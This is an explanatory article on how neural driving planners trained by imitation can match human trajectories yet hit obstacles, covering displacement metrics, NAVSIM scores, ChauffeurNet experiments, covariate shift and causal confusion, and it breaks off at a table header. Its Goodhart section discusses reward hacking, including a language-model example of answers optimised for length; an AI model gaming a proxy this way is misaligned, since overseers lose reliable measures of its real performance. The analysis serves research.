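# Driving planners that match human trajectories but miss obstacles: a case of Goodhart's law

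## How planners learn from human driving, and how their plans are graded

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. A separate controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake. Many research groups train neural networks as planners on recordings of people driving, hoping that a network that reproduces what a careful driver did will also drive carefully. They commonly grade the planner by measuring how far its planned path lies from the path the human took.

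A planner can score better on closeness to human trajectories while driving worse. Its plan can lie within centimetres of the human's on average and still hit a parked car, mount a kerb or fail to stop for a pedestrian. Researchers have measured versions of this failure since 2018, when Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, published experiments on a planner called ChauffeurNet. The failure is a case of Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

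### What the network learns from

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical set-up, based on a Waymo dataset. The planner receives images from eight cameras covering all directions around the car, the car's positions, speeds and accelerations over the past four seconds, and a route command to go straight, left or right. It must output the car's path over the next five seconds as waypoints a quarter of a second apart. The route command doesn't specify speed or small manoeuvres, so the network has to determine from the images whether to edge around an object in the lane, for example.

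Some early networks put out steering commands directly. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that waypoints have largely replaced these commands because an engineer can check a path against the road edge and the other cars, which is hard to do with a steering angle alone. Paths are also easy to compare with each other.

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, trains a network to reproduce human driving. The training program picks a moment from a recording and gives the network only the recording up to that moment. The network proposes a path. The program measures the distance between this path and the one the human took next, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that distance, and repeats the process with another moment. In the simplest version, the program treats the human's path as the only right answer,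 and no car drives the path the network proposes.

For nuPlan, a planning dataset and benchmark, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, collected 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They told their drivers to drive naturally and safely, and excluded automated driving because a planner might pick up its bad habits. Even recordings this extensive cover mainly the situations that competent driving leads to. A network that drifts slightly to one side reaches a position good drivers are seldom in, so it has had little training for it and may drift further. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the network encounters is usually called covariate shift.

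Similarity to human driving became the standard grade for much the same reasons that imitation became the standard training method. Recordings are plentiful, and each one includes the human's trajectory to compare against. Comparing two lists of coordinates is quick, needs no simulator, and gives the same result every time. By contrast, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that testing a planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, takes hours per model and gives results that vary from run to run.

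The other reason is that the human path is almost always safe. On the test scenes of the NAVSIM benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024) gives human drivers 100 out of 100 both for avoiding at-fault collisions and for staying on the road. These perfect scores are partly due to selection, because the benchmark's designers had removed every scene in which the human path scored poorly overall, and a collision would have been enough for that. They removed these scenes largely to eliminate annotation errors, such as misplaced outlines of other vehicles. Still, few people would dispute that drivers instructed to be careful rarely crash. But it is doubtful whether a path is safe just because it is close to a safe human path.

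### Distance from the human path

The general term for the gap between the two paths is displacement error, or L2 error after the mathematical name for straight-line distance. Write $p_t$ for the human's position at time step $t$, $\hat p_t$ for the planned position, and $H$ for the number of steps. *PAVE* (2025), a paper on a dataset for testing production vehicles, gives the two usual versions, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE):

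$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_H-p_H\rVert_2$$

If a plan's three waypoints are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 m from the human driver's, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.5 m and its final displacement error (FDE) is 1.0 m. A benchmark averages each metric over all its scenes.

Neither formula includes the road or the objects on it, and both measure how far a plan is from the human's trajectory but not in which direction. In an invented example, a human driver approaches a stationary car and stops 1.5 m short of it. One plan stops 2 m earlier than the human did, 3.5 m short of the car. Another stops 2 m later, which puts its front bumper half a metre inside the car. Both have an FDE of exactly 2 m, and if they deviate from the human's trajectory by equal and opposite amounts at each moment along the way, their ADE is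 the same too. A plan that crashes can even score better than one that doesn't, since a plan that stops 1.6 m late hits the car but has a lower FDE than the plan that stops 2 m early.

A good plan can also have a large error. A driver who comes up behind a delivery van might wait or pull out and pass, and both can be good driving, but the recording holds only one of them. Xu and colleagues object to ADE for this reason. Guan and colleagues add that once the car has deviated a little, the recorded path may no longer be feasible or even desirable. So the size of the error does not establish whether a plan is good.

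### Open loop, closed loop and a compromise

Open-loop evaluation grades plans against a recording of a human driving. The planner's next input comes from the recording, whatever the planner proposes. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions determine its later inputs. Suppose a planner steers ten centimetres too far to the right each second. In open loop, every new plan starts from the human's position in the lane, so the errors never accumulate. In closed loop, the car is half a metre off after five seconds and may be on the kerb soon after.

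ADE can still be computed in closed loop, but it means something different because the car's own choices have already changed the scene. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) treats closed-loop ADE as a measure of how similarly two drivers behaved.

A planner with a low open-loop error can still score poorly in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues collected published results for seven planners that had both a displacement error and a Driving Score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for infractions. UniAD, a much-cited planner from 2023, had the smallest error of the seven (0.73 m) but the second-lowest Driving Score (37.72). Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the highest score (65.89).

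Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few planners (p = 0.43). The seven pairs of values in their table give about −0.14. The correlation should be negative if low error goes with good driving, but here it is negative only because of one planner, TCP, which had by far the largest error and also drove worst. Among the other six, higher error went weakly with higher scores. Seven planners are too few to establish whether error predicts driving quality, but these results give little reason to trust it for telling good planners apart.

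NAVSIM is an attempt to get some of the benefit of closed-loop testing at open-loop prices. The planner sees one real scene and commits to a plan for four seconds. A simulated controller then drives a simulated car along that plan, updating ten times a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The benchmark scores the simulated outcome and leaves the distance to the human path out of it. The score is PDMS, the Predictive Driver Model Score:

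$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\text{no-collision}\times\text{on-road}\times\frac{5\times\text{progress}+5\times\text{time-to-collision}+2\times\text{comfort}}{12}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The no-collision term drops to 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. The on-road term is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route, as a fraction of the distance a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely have covered. The time-to-collision term is 1 unless, at some point in the four seconds, keeping the same speed and heading would soon lead to a crash. Comfort depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits.

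A plan that passes every check and makes 80% of the possible progress therefore scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If the same plan hits a pedestrian, it scores 0, because the first two terms multiply everything else. Under this measure, the two plans in the stationary-car example no longer tie.

Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on the NAVSIM test scenes. They lose nearly all the missing points on progress, which is measured against a planner with perfect information about its surroundings. *S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the benchmark applies the formula to each scene separately and then averages the results. Applying the formula to the average subscores in a results table therefore usually gives the wrong answer. UniAD's average subscores, for example, give about 79, while its actual PDMS is 83.4. The gap probably arises because failures cluster, so one bad scene lowers several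 averages at once. NAVSIM's second version has an extended score, EPDMS, which adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplying terms, and lane keeping and a further comfort check to the weighted average.

PDMS follows closed-loop results better than displacement error does. *NAVSIM* compared PDMS with nuPlan's displacement-based score on 151 planners, 37 of them rule-based and 114 learned, and reports that PDMS matched closed-loop scores more closely for every type of planner. In the Bench2Drive comparison, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and Driving Score across eight planners. This is not a controlled comparison with the correlation for displacement error, because the eight planners only partly overlap with the seven used for that figure, and the Driving Scores come from a different version of the benchmark's rules. PDMS also has weaknesses,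 which appear once developers train planners to raise it.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a narrower, testable version, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

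The regressional variant requires only noise. If the proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus a random error, choosing the highest $M$ favors both a high $G$ and a lucky error, so the winner tends to be worse than it looks. If a team trains fifty networks and keeps the one with the lowest ADE, it is selecting partly for wobbles that happened to match those of the recorded drivers. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed noise does only mild damage, but if very large errors are common enough, a higher $M$ goes with a *lower* $G$ among the top scorers.

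In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. A planner with a 1 m error probably drives better than one with a 3 m error, but the difference between 0.35 m and 0.30 m may have nothing to do with safety. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp and ordinary cases show no sign of it.

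The causal variant occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that was only indirectly linked to the goal. An attentive driver foresees trouble and so brakes gently and seldom crashes, but a planner trained to brake gently learns to do that without learning to foresee trouble. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length produces answers that are longer without being better.

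Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, an entrant in a driving competition who cares only about the ranking might submit a path that no physical car could follow. nuPlan passes every plan through a controller, partly to prevent this kind of cheating. Real failures often involve more than one variant of Goodhart's law.

### A bad proxy, or a proxy that went bad

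In the stationary-car example, the metric is flawed before any optimisation takes place. Displacement error gives a safe stop and a collision the same grade even if no network has been trained on it, and the remedy is to measure something else. A different fault arises when a proxy tracks its goal at first and stops doing so only when someone selects hard for it. In that case, a check made before that selection won't reveal the fault.

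*Correlated Proxies* (2024) turns the second fault into a definition. Take a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy reward qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy did:

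$$J(\pi, R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R_{\text{true}})$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. In the paper's traffic example, a policy that maximises average speed can earn a lower true reward than human drivers do. Speed looks like a sensible thing to maximise because, under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same test.

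There is little hope of finding a proxy that cannot be hacked. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, when every randomised policy is allowed, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless as a guide. Real training explores far fewer policies, so the theorem does not mean that every proxy will fail in practice.

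Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that a driving score that ranks existing plans correctly may not correctly rank the plans produced by optimising it. The planners in the Bench2Drive comparison had already been trained on demonstrated driving, so the weak correlation for displacement error could mean that the measure never worked, or that it stopped working once all the planners had been trained on it.

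A second invented example shows how selecting planners by a reasonable-looking measure can favor one that misses obstacles. In a test set of 1,000 scenes, 5 contain an obstacle. Planner P does not respond to obstacles. It errs by 0.30 m in the 995 ordinary scenes and by 4 m in the other five, where the human swerved or braked and P carried on. Planner Q avoids the obstacles and errs by 0.35 m in every scene.

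$$\mathrm{ADE}_P=\frac{995\times0.30+5\times4}{1000}=0.3185\ \text{m}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ADE}_Q=0.35\ \text{m}$$

Planner P ranks first on average displacement error (ADE) but crashes five times. ADE might well have ranked planners sensibly if their errors were a metre or more, since a network that cannot follow a lane has a large error and also hits things. The ranking goes wrong among the planners with the lowest errors, which are the ones people choose between.

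Training on the same average favors ordinary scenes in the same way. Cutting the error by 2 cm in every ordinary scene lowers the total by 19.9 m, almost as much as eliminating the 4 m error in each of the five obstacle scenes. The first may well be easier for a network with limited capacity or data to learn. Q would score better only if the set had at least 14 obstacle scenes instead of 5.

PDMS would rank Q first, as long as Q's detours don't lower its score much elsewhere. If both planners score 0.95 in every scene where they do not crash, the five zeros lower P's score by a little under half a point out of 100. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.56 points that *NAVSIM* reports between copies of one planner trained from different random starting points.

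Five scenes in a thousand may also be too high a rate for the harder kinds of obstacle. Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult, unusual situations, including construction zones and sudden cut-ins as well as animals and furniture on the road. After human review, about 0.03% of the driving qualified. If obstacles appeared in P's test set at that rate, all of P's failures together would add roughly one millimetre to its average error.

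## The parked car: Waymo's ChauffeurNet experiments of 2018

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested how far imitation could take a planner by training a network on about 60 days of continuous driving. The network still got stuck behind, or ran into, a car parked on a narrow street when it had room to pass. The researchers then trained four more versions, changing the training slightly each time, and ran all five through the same simulated situations.

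The network receives drawings of the scene from above instead of camera images. A separate perception system locates the other road users, and software then draws a stack of images, each covering 80 by 80 metres at 20 cm per pixel. These show lanes, kerbs, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, and the car's own outline and past positions. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians appear as rectangles. The images extend 64 m ahead of the car.

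The network uses these images to produce ten waypoints, 0.2 seconds apart, so each plan covers two seconds. It also predicts the car's heading and speed at each waypoint, and a map of the pixels the car's body will cover.

The input shows every vehicle as a rectangle in the right place, so perception errors cannot explain a collision with a parked car. Drawn scenes are also easy to alter. Moving the car half a metre to the left only requires redrawing the image, but would be difficult in camera footage. Several of the later versions depend on such alterations.

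The paper reports 30 million training examples in one place and 26 million in another. Sixty days at one example every 0.2 seconds comes to 25.9 million, so the lower figure is probably more accurate. The researchers left out motorway driving, which needs a longer view ahead, and long periods when the car stood still.

### Why the recordings say little about collisions

The pure imitation loss measures how well the network predicts the human driver's position, heading and speed, and the pixels the human's car covered. Like displacement error, it does not account for other objects.

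The network can still learn some avoidance, because human paths bend around rectangles and it has to bend its own to predict them well. But the recordings contain no collisions, so the network never gets an example of what to avoid. Bansal and colleagues describe collision avoidance in such data as implicit, and expect it to generalise poorly. Waymo's own account of the work, *Learning to Drive* (2018), explains that these examples are missing because nobody wants expert drivers to climb kerbs or nearly crash just to show a network how to recover.

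### Five versions of the training

The baseline model, M0, learned by imitation alone. The researchers hid the car's past positions in half of its training examples so that the network could not simply continue the car's earlier motion.

For M1, the researchers added altered recordings to the training data. They kept the start and end of a recorded path, moved its midpoint at random by up to 0.5 m along each axis, and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the result and discarded curves too sharp to be practical. This gave the network examples in which the car is off course and the target path leads back to the lane. Each altered example counted for a tenth of a real one, so that the network would not learn to swerve. The researchers deliberately kept some altered paths that ran off the road or through other vehicles.

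M2 added what the paper calls environment losses, which penalise bad outcomes directly. The collision loss measures how far the car's predicted body overlaps with other road users:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y}B_k(x,y)\cdot Obj_k(x,y)$$

Here $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the car will cover pixel $(x,y)$ at step $k$ of the plan. $Obj_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel then and 0 otherwise, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image. If a parked car occupies 30 pixels and the network estimates a probability of 0.8 for each, those pixels add 24 to the sum. If the plan shifts left until the probability drops to 0.1, they add only 3.

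With ordinary recordings, this loss soon stops having any effect. The human's path never overlaps with another vehicle, so once the network predicts paths close to the human's, the overlap is almost zero in every training example. In the altered recordings, some paths do run through other vehicles, so the training data includes collisions without requiring real crashes, and the loss keeps having an effect throughout training.

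Comparing M1 with M2 cannot isolate the effect of the collision loss, because M2 also added several other losses. One penalises leaving the road, and another penalises any part of the car's predicted body that lies outside a car-wide strip along the target path, regardless of speed. Two more train the network to predict where other road users will go and which pixels are road.

The altered recordings also create a conflict. When an altered path runs through a parked car, the imitation losses reward the network for copying the crash while the collision loss penalises it. M3 and M4 deal with this by weakening imitation. The total loss is

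$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\text{imit}}\sum\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+w_{\text{env}}\sum\mathcal{L}_{\text{environment}}$$

where both weights are 1 for M2. M3 lowers $w_{\text{imit}}$ to 0.5 for every example. M4 uses a method that Bansal and colleagues call imitation dropout: for each example, a random draw with even odds sets $w_{\text{imit}}$ to either 0 or 1. The average weight is 0.5 in both versions, but M4 trains on many examples in which only the environment losses count. Even in those examples it does not ignore the target path entirely, because the strip along that path belongs to the environment losses.

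### What happened at the parked car

The researchers first tested all five versions on stop signs, red lights and lane following, with 20 scenarios for each. Every version did well, so a test of only ordinary driving would have shown little difference between them.

For the harder test, Waymo's researchers placed a parked vehicle on the right shoulder of a two-way street, between the planner's car and a stop sign. Four locations and five starting speeds gave 20 scenarios. The planner drove in closed loop, meaning that a simulator moved the car according to each plan and redrew the images from its new position. Two other tests also had 20 scenarios each. In one, the car started off-centre and at an angle while approaching a curve. In the other, it started behind a slower car. The table converts the percentages in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) into numbers of scenarios.

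| Version | Training | Parked car: passed / hit / stuck | Off course: recovered | Slow car: slowed / hit / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only | 4 / 10 / 6 | 0 | 15 / 0 / 5 |
| M1 | M0 plus altered paths | 11 / 9 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | 8 / 12 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M3 | M2 with imitation weight halved | 11 / 9 / 0 | 20 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 18 / 2 / 0 | 20 | 17 / 1 / 2 |

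M0, M1, M2 and M3 all hit the parked car about half the time, while M4 hit it in 10% of scenarios. Adding a penalty for collisions evidently wasn't enough, since M2 had that penalty but hit the car slightly more often than M1, though a difference of three scenarios means little. Halving the weight on imitation did not bring collisions below M1's level either.

The gap between M3 and M4 is harder to attribute to chance. If the scenarios were independent trials, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). But the scenarios share four locations, so they are not fully independent. The paper also gives only one result per version, so it is unclear how much the numbers would change if the same version were trained again. Nor does the paper explain why a random weight of 0 or 1 should work so much better than a constant weight with the same average.

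M4's 10% is not an estimate of how often it would hit parked cars in traffic. Bansal and colleagues note that in some scenarios the car approaches so fast that it may be physically unable to avoid the collision. That can explain at most two of each version's collisions, because M4 got past the parked car in 18 of the 20 scenarios. Each of the other four versions hit the parked car at least seven times when it could have passed.

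M4 was worse than M3 behind a slow car. In the two scenarios with the greatest difference in speed, M4 tried to go around the car ahead and grazed the left edge of the road, which the researchers call over-aggressive. Perhaps the training that made the network better at steering around a stationary car also made it more likely to steer around one it should have followed. M0 never hit the slow car, but it stopped completely and got stuck in five scenarios.

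To check what M4 was responding to, the researchers ran 20 scenarios with and without the other vehicles in the input images, and another 20 with and without the stop signs. M4 behaved correctly in all of them. For example, it stopped behind a stationary vehicle and drove on when the vehicle was removed from the image.

All the collisions in these tests were simulated. M4 also drove a real car, a Chrysler Pacifica minivan, on Waymo's private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. Waymo's vehicles on public roads used a different planner at the time, which combined machine learning with explicit reasoning about many possible actions. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their network was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning methods.

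Parked cars remained a difficulty in Waymo's later research. *Imitation Is Not Enough* includes an animation in which MGAIL, an imitation-based planner, continues along a narrow road with vehicles parked on both sides and collides. A planner trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning slows down in the same scene. The animation is a chosen example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

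### Lower error, worse driving

Bansal and colleagues also tested M0 and M4 in open loop, measuring displacement error on 10,000 recorded examples of human driving. M0 had the lower error, so a team choosing by that measure would have picked it over M4, even though M0 hit the parked car in ten scenarios and M4 hit it in two.

This result is unsurprising because M0 was trained only to match human driving, which is what the test measured. Part of M4's training used altered paths and examples with no imitation losses, which probably made it less accurate on ordinary roads. M4 also learned to handle situations that are rare in recordings of good drivers, but because they are rare, this ability does little to improve its average result on such recordings. The invented planners P and Q differ in the same way.

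The paper compares only M0 and M4 on ordinary recordings, so it shows just one pair in which the version with lower error drove worse. This does not establish how error and driving quality relate across all five versions. Later work measured the same reversal with more planners.

Distance from the target path was more informative when the researchers altered test recordings in the same way as the training recordings, so that the car began off course. M0 now had a larger error than M1, because its plans tended to veer off instead of returning to the original path. This agrees with the closed-loop tests, where M1 recovered in half the scenarios and M0 in none. But M1 still hit the parked car nine times, compared with ten for M0. If a test includes cars that are off course, measuring distance can reveal that a planner fails to recover, but it can still miss that the planner will hit something.

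### How small errors compound

M0's failure to recover even once is a clear case of covariate shift. The standard mathematical account of the problem comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

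$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy over $T$ steps, with each step costing at most 1. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the learner's is $\pi$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert's driving leads to. An open-loop test draws on the same situations.

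With an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost over 100 steps, or 20 seconds of driving at five steps a second, can be as high as $100^2\times0.001=10$. If errors did not compound and each affected only one step, the extra cost would be $100\times0.001=0.1$. Doubling the drive to 40 seconds raises the limit to 40, but raises the cost without compounding only to 0.2.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for the square. Suppose that a learner which makes one mistake is lost for the rest of the task. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then pays for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected cost is therefore

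$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

when mistakes are rare. In the example it comes to about 4.9, roughly half the limit but still 49 times the cost without compounding. One factor of $T$ arises because a longer drive offers more chances to make the first mistake, and the other because more time remains in which to pay for it.

The bound describes the worst case, and Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations its *own* driving leads to, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=3$, the example gives 0.3 instead of 10. A drift of 20 cm in an empty lane has a small $u$, since a competent driver soon corrects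 it. Steering towards a parked car at close range can have a very large $u$, because even an expert can't undo a crash.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to achieve a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. In each round, the learner drives, the expert labels the situations it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning* reports that this worked better than earlier methods in tests that included steering a car in a racing game. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard remedy for compounding errors.

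On a real road, DAgger would mean letting an unreliable planner make mistakes so that an expert could label the situations that resulted. Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid exposing demonstrators to such situations, so they altered paths in existing recordings instead. This produces a much narrower range of situations than DAgger, which collects those that the planner's own mistakes lead to, because each alteration only moves the midpoint of a path at random, by at most half a metre along each axis. Even so, altered paths alone raised the number of recoveries from 0 to 10 out of 20.

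Training on altered paths helped far less with the parked car. M1 no longer got stuck behind it, but hit it almost as often as M0. Covariate shift can help explain how a planner ends up too close to an obstacle, or too fast in a situation that careful drivers would have approached slowly. But correcting for that shift does not add the missing penalty for hitting the obstacle. Of the versions with such a penalty, only M4 hit the parked car much less often.

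The square law also fits driving less well than is often assumed. It counts any departure from the expert's action as an error, which suits a choice among a few discrete actions. A planner that outputs coordinates almost never matches the human's exactly, so its error rate would be close to 1 and the bound would not limit how badly it could drive. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes a similar objection to applying results for discrete choices to continuous control.

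With continuous actions, errors can compound faster than the square law suggests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system whose own dynamics are stable. This happens because each deviation leads an imperfect learner to a slightly worse action, which enlarges the deviation. If every step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, one centimetre would become 1.2 m after 50 steps, or ten seconds at ChauffeurNet's interval. According to the paper, expert data that covers the possible situations well avoids this compounding, even when the dynamics are unstable.

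## Copying the car's own past motion

Waymo's researchers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples for all five versions of their planner. *ChauffeurNet* explains why with the example of a stop sign. In a recording, a human who is about to stop at the sign has usually started slowing down already, and the trail of past positions, which can go back eight seconds, shows this. The network can therefore predict the stop by continuing the deceleration, without using the sign. When the network drives the car itself, the trail shows its own past motion, which contains no deceleration to continue, so the car drives past the sign.

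### Why repeating the last action scores well

In an invented minute of driving, recorded at five steps a second, the human brakes once, for three seconds, because a pedestrian steps into the road. A rule that always repeats the human's previous action is wrong at only two of the 300 steps: the one where the braking starts and the one just after it ends. A network that responds to the pedestrian, but starts and stops braking two steps late, is wrong at four steps, so its error is twice as high. Training that minimizes this error favors the rule that ignores the pedestrian.

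When each controls the car, the second network brakes 0.4 seconds late. The copying rule repeats its own previous action, which was not braking, so it never brakes. Its two errors on the recording were at the only two steps where the driver changed actions.

This is a form of covariate shift, since every stop in the training data came with a deceleration that is missing once the network drives. The car can fail to stop even when it has not drifted from the human's path.

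Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can infer past actions from its input. Driving meets the first condition because people hold the brake or accelerator for seconds at a time. Two consecutive camera images may be enough for the network to infer past actions.

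Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, most of which walked or ran. They trained networks on two consecutive observations and measured how well a separate program could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the trained network's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the network. Some of the networks trained to control a running robot never moved it from its starting position.

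### The brake light on the dashboard

The copycat problem is a common case of causal confusion, in which a network treats something that accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the term "causal confusion" and illustrates it with two hypothetical networks. One receives an image of the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well. When the networks control the car, the second drives better despite having less information, because the first brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

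The researchers tested the idea on five simple tasks: MountainCar (in which a weak car has to climb a hill), the hopping robot, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave only one of them the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and the hopping task, that network received the action as an extra input, and the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, the action was a digit drawn on the screen, and the other network received the ordinary screen.

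Both networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks were in control, the one with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the other's performance, or never matched it. In Pong, the network with the extra information had lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored lower in the game.

For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two inputs that the expert actually used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654. A network that ranked inputs by how well they predict the expert would therefore rank the previous action above one of the true causes.

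De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Dequan Wang and others trained planners in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past path as input. Adding the path reduced the error on held-out recordings from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance driven fell from 269 to 145, interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94, and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the path), so they would be weak evidence alone, but all three driving measures got worse. The training data already included deliberately disturbed driving, so examples of recovery had not removed the problem.

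### Searching for the true causes

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues run experiments to find out which inputs matter. They first train one network with a random mask that switches each input on or off. The network also receives the mask, so it learns a separate way of acting for every combination of inputs. For Pong, they compress each screen to 30 numbers, which gives $2^{30}$, or about a billion, combinations.

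The search over these combinations then works in one of two ways. In the first, the network plays a full episode with one mask, and the program records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and the program uses these estimates to choose more promising masks. The regression needs only one weight per input, plus a constant, so the program doesn't have to test a billion combinations. In the second, an expert says what to do in the situations where the masks lead to the most different actions, and the program looks for the mask whose actions best match the expert's answers.

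Playing episodes and querying an expert both identified the true causes in MountainCar and the hopping task. The first method took only tens of episodes. The second needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in the hopping task. But expert queries did not work in the Atari games, possibly because agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for the game score.

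The method also needs each input to be either a cause or a distraction. When the researchers mathematically mixed the MountainCar inputs, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera images don't separate causes from distractions so neatly, and de Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in simplified settings. On a road, the first method would also involve letting a car drive with masks that hide pedestrians, so it would realistically require a simulator.

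*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that only requires control over the state in which each run starts, without an expert to question or a reward. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks an input that influences the expert. The test problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simple robot arm, were again small.

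### A stopped car stays stopped

A planner can take the shortcut without any record of the past, because the car's current speed reveals a lot about what it was doing a moment ago. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found this in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), with a network that received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and learned from a software driver in the CARLA simulator.

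In that driver's recordings, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped at the next step. The network can therefore predict "no acceleration" from a speed of zero, without responding to the light. When the network drives, it may stop and never start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an instance if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

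When the researchers compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of episodes that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of data. The networks trained on 10 hours performed best overall in most conditions. All the data came from one simulated town, and the researchers suspect that the extra hours added many more ordinary moments but little variety.

Their remedy was to also train the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. The part of the network that processes images then has to pick up visual evidence about speed, such as traffic lights, bends and free space ahead. The part that chooses the action can use this evidence instead of relying entirely on the speed reading. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

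| Traffic | Training town: without / with speed prediction | New town and weather: without / with speed prediction |
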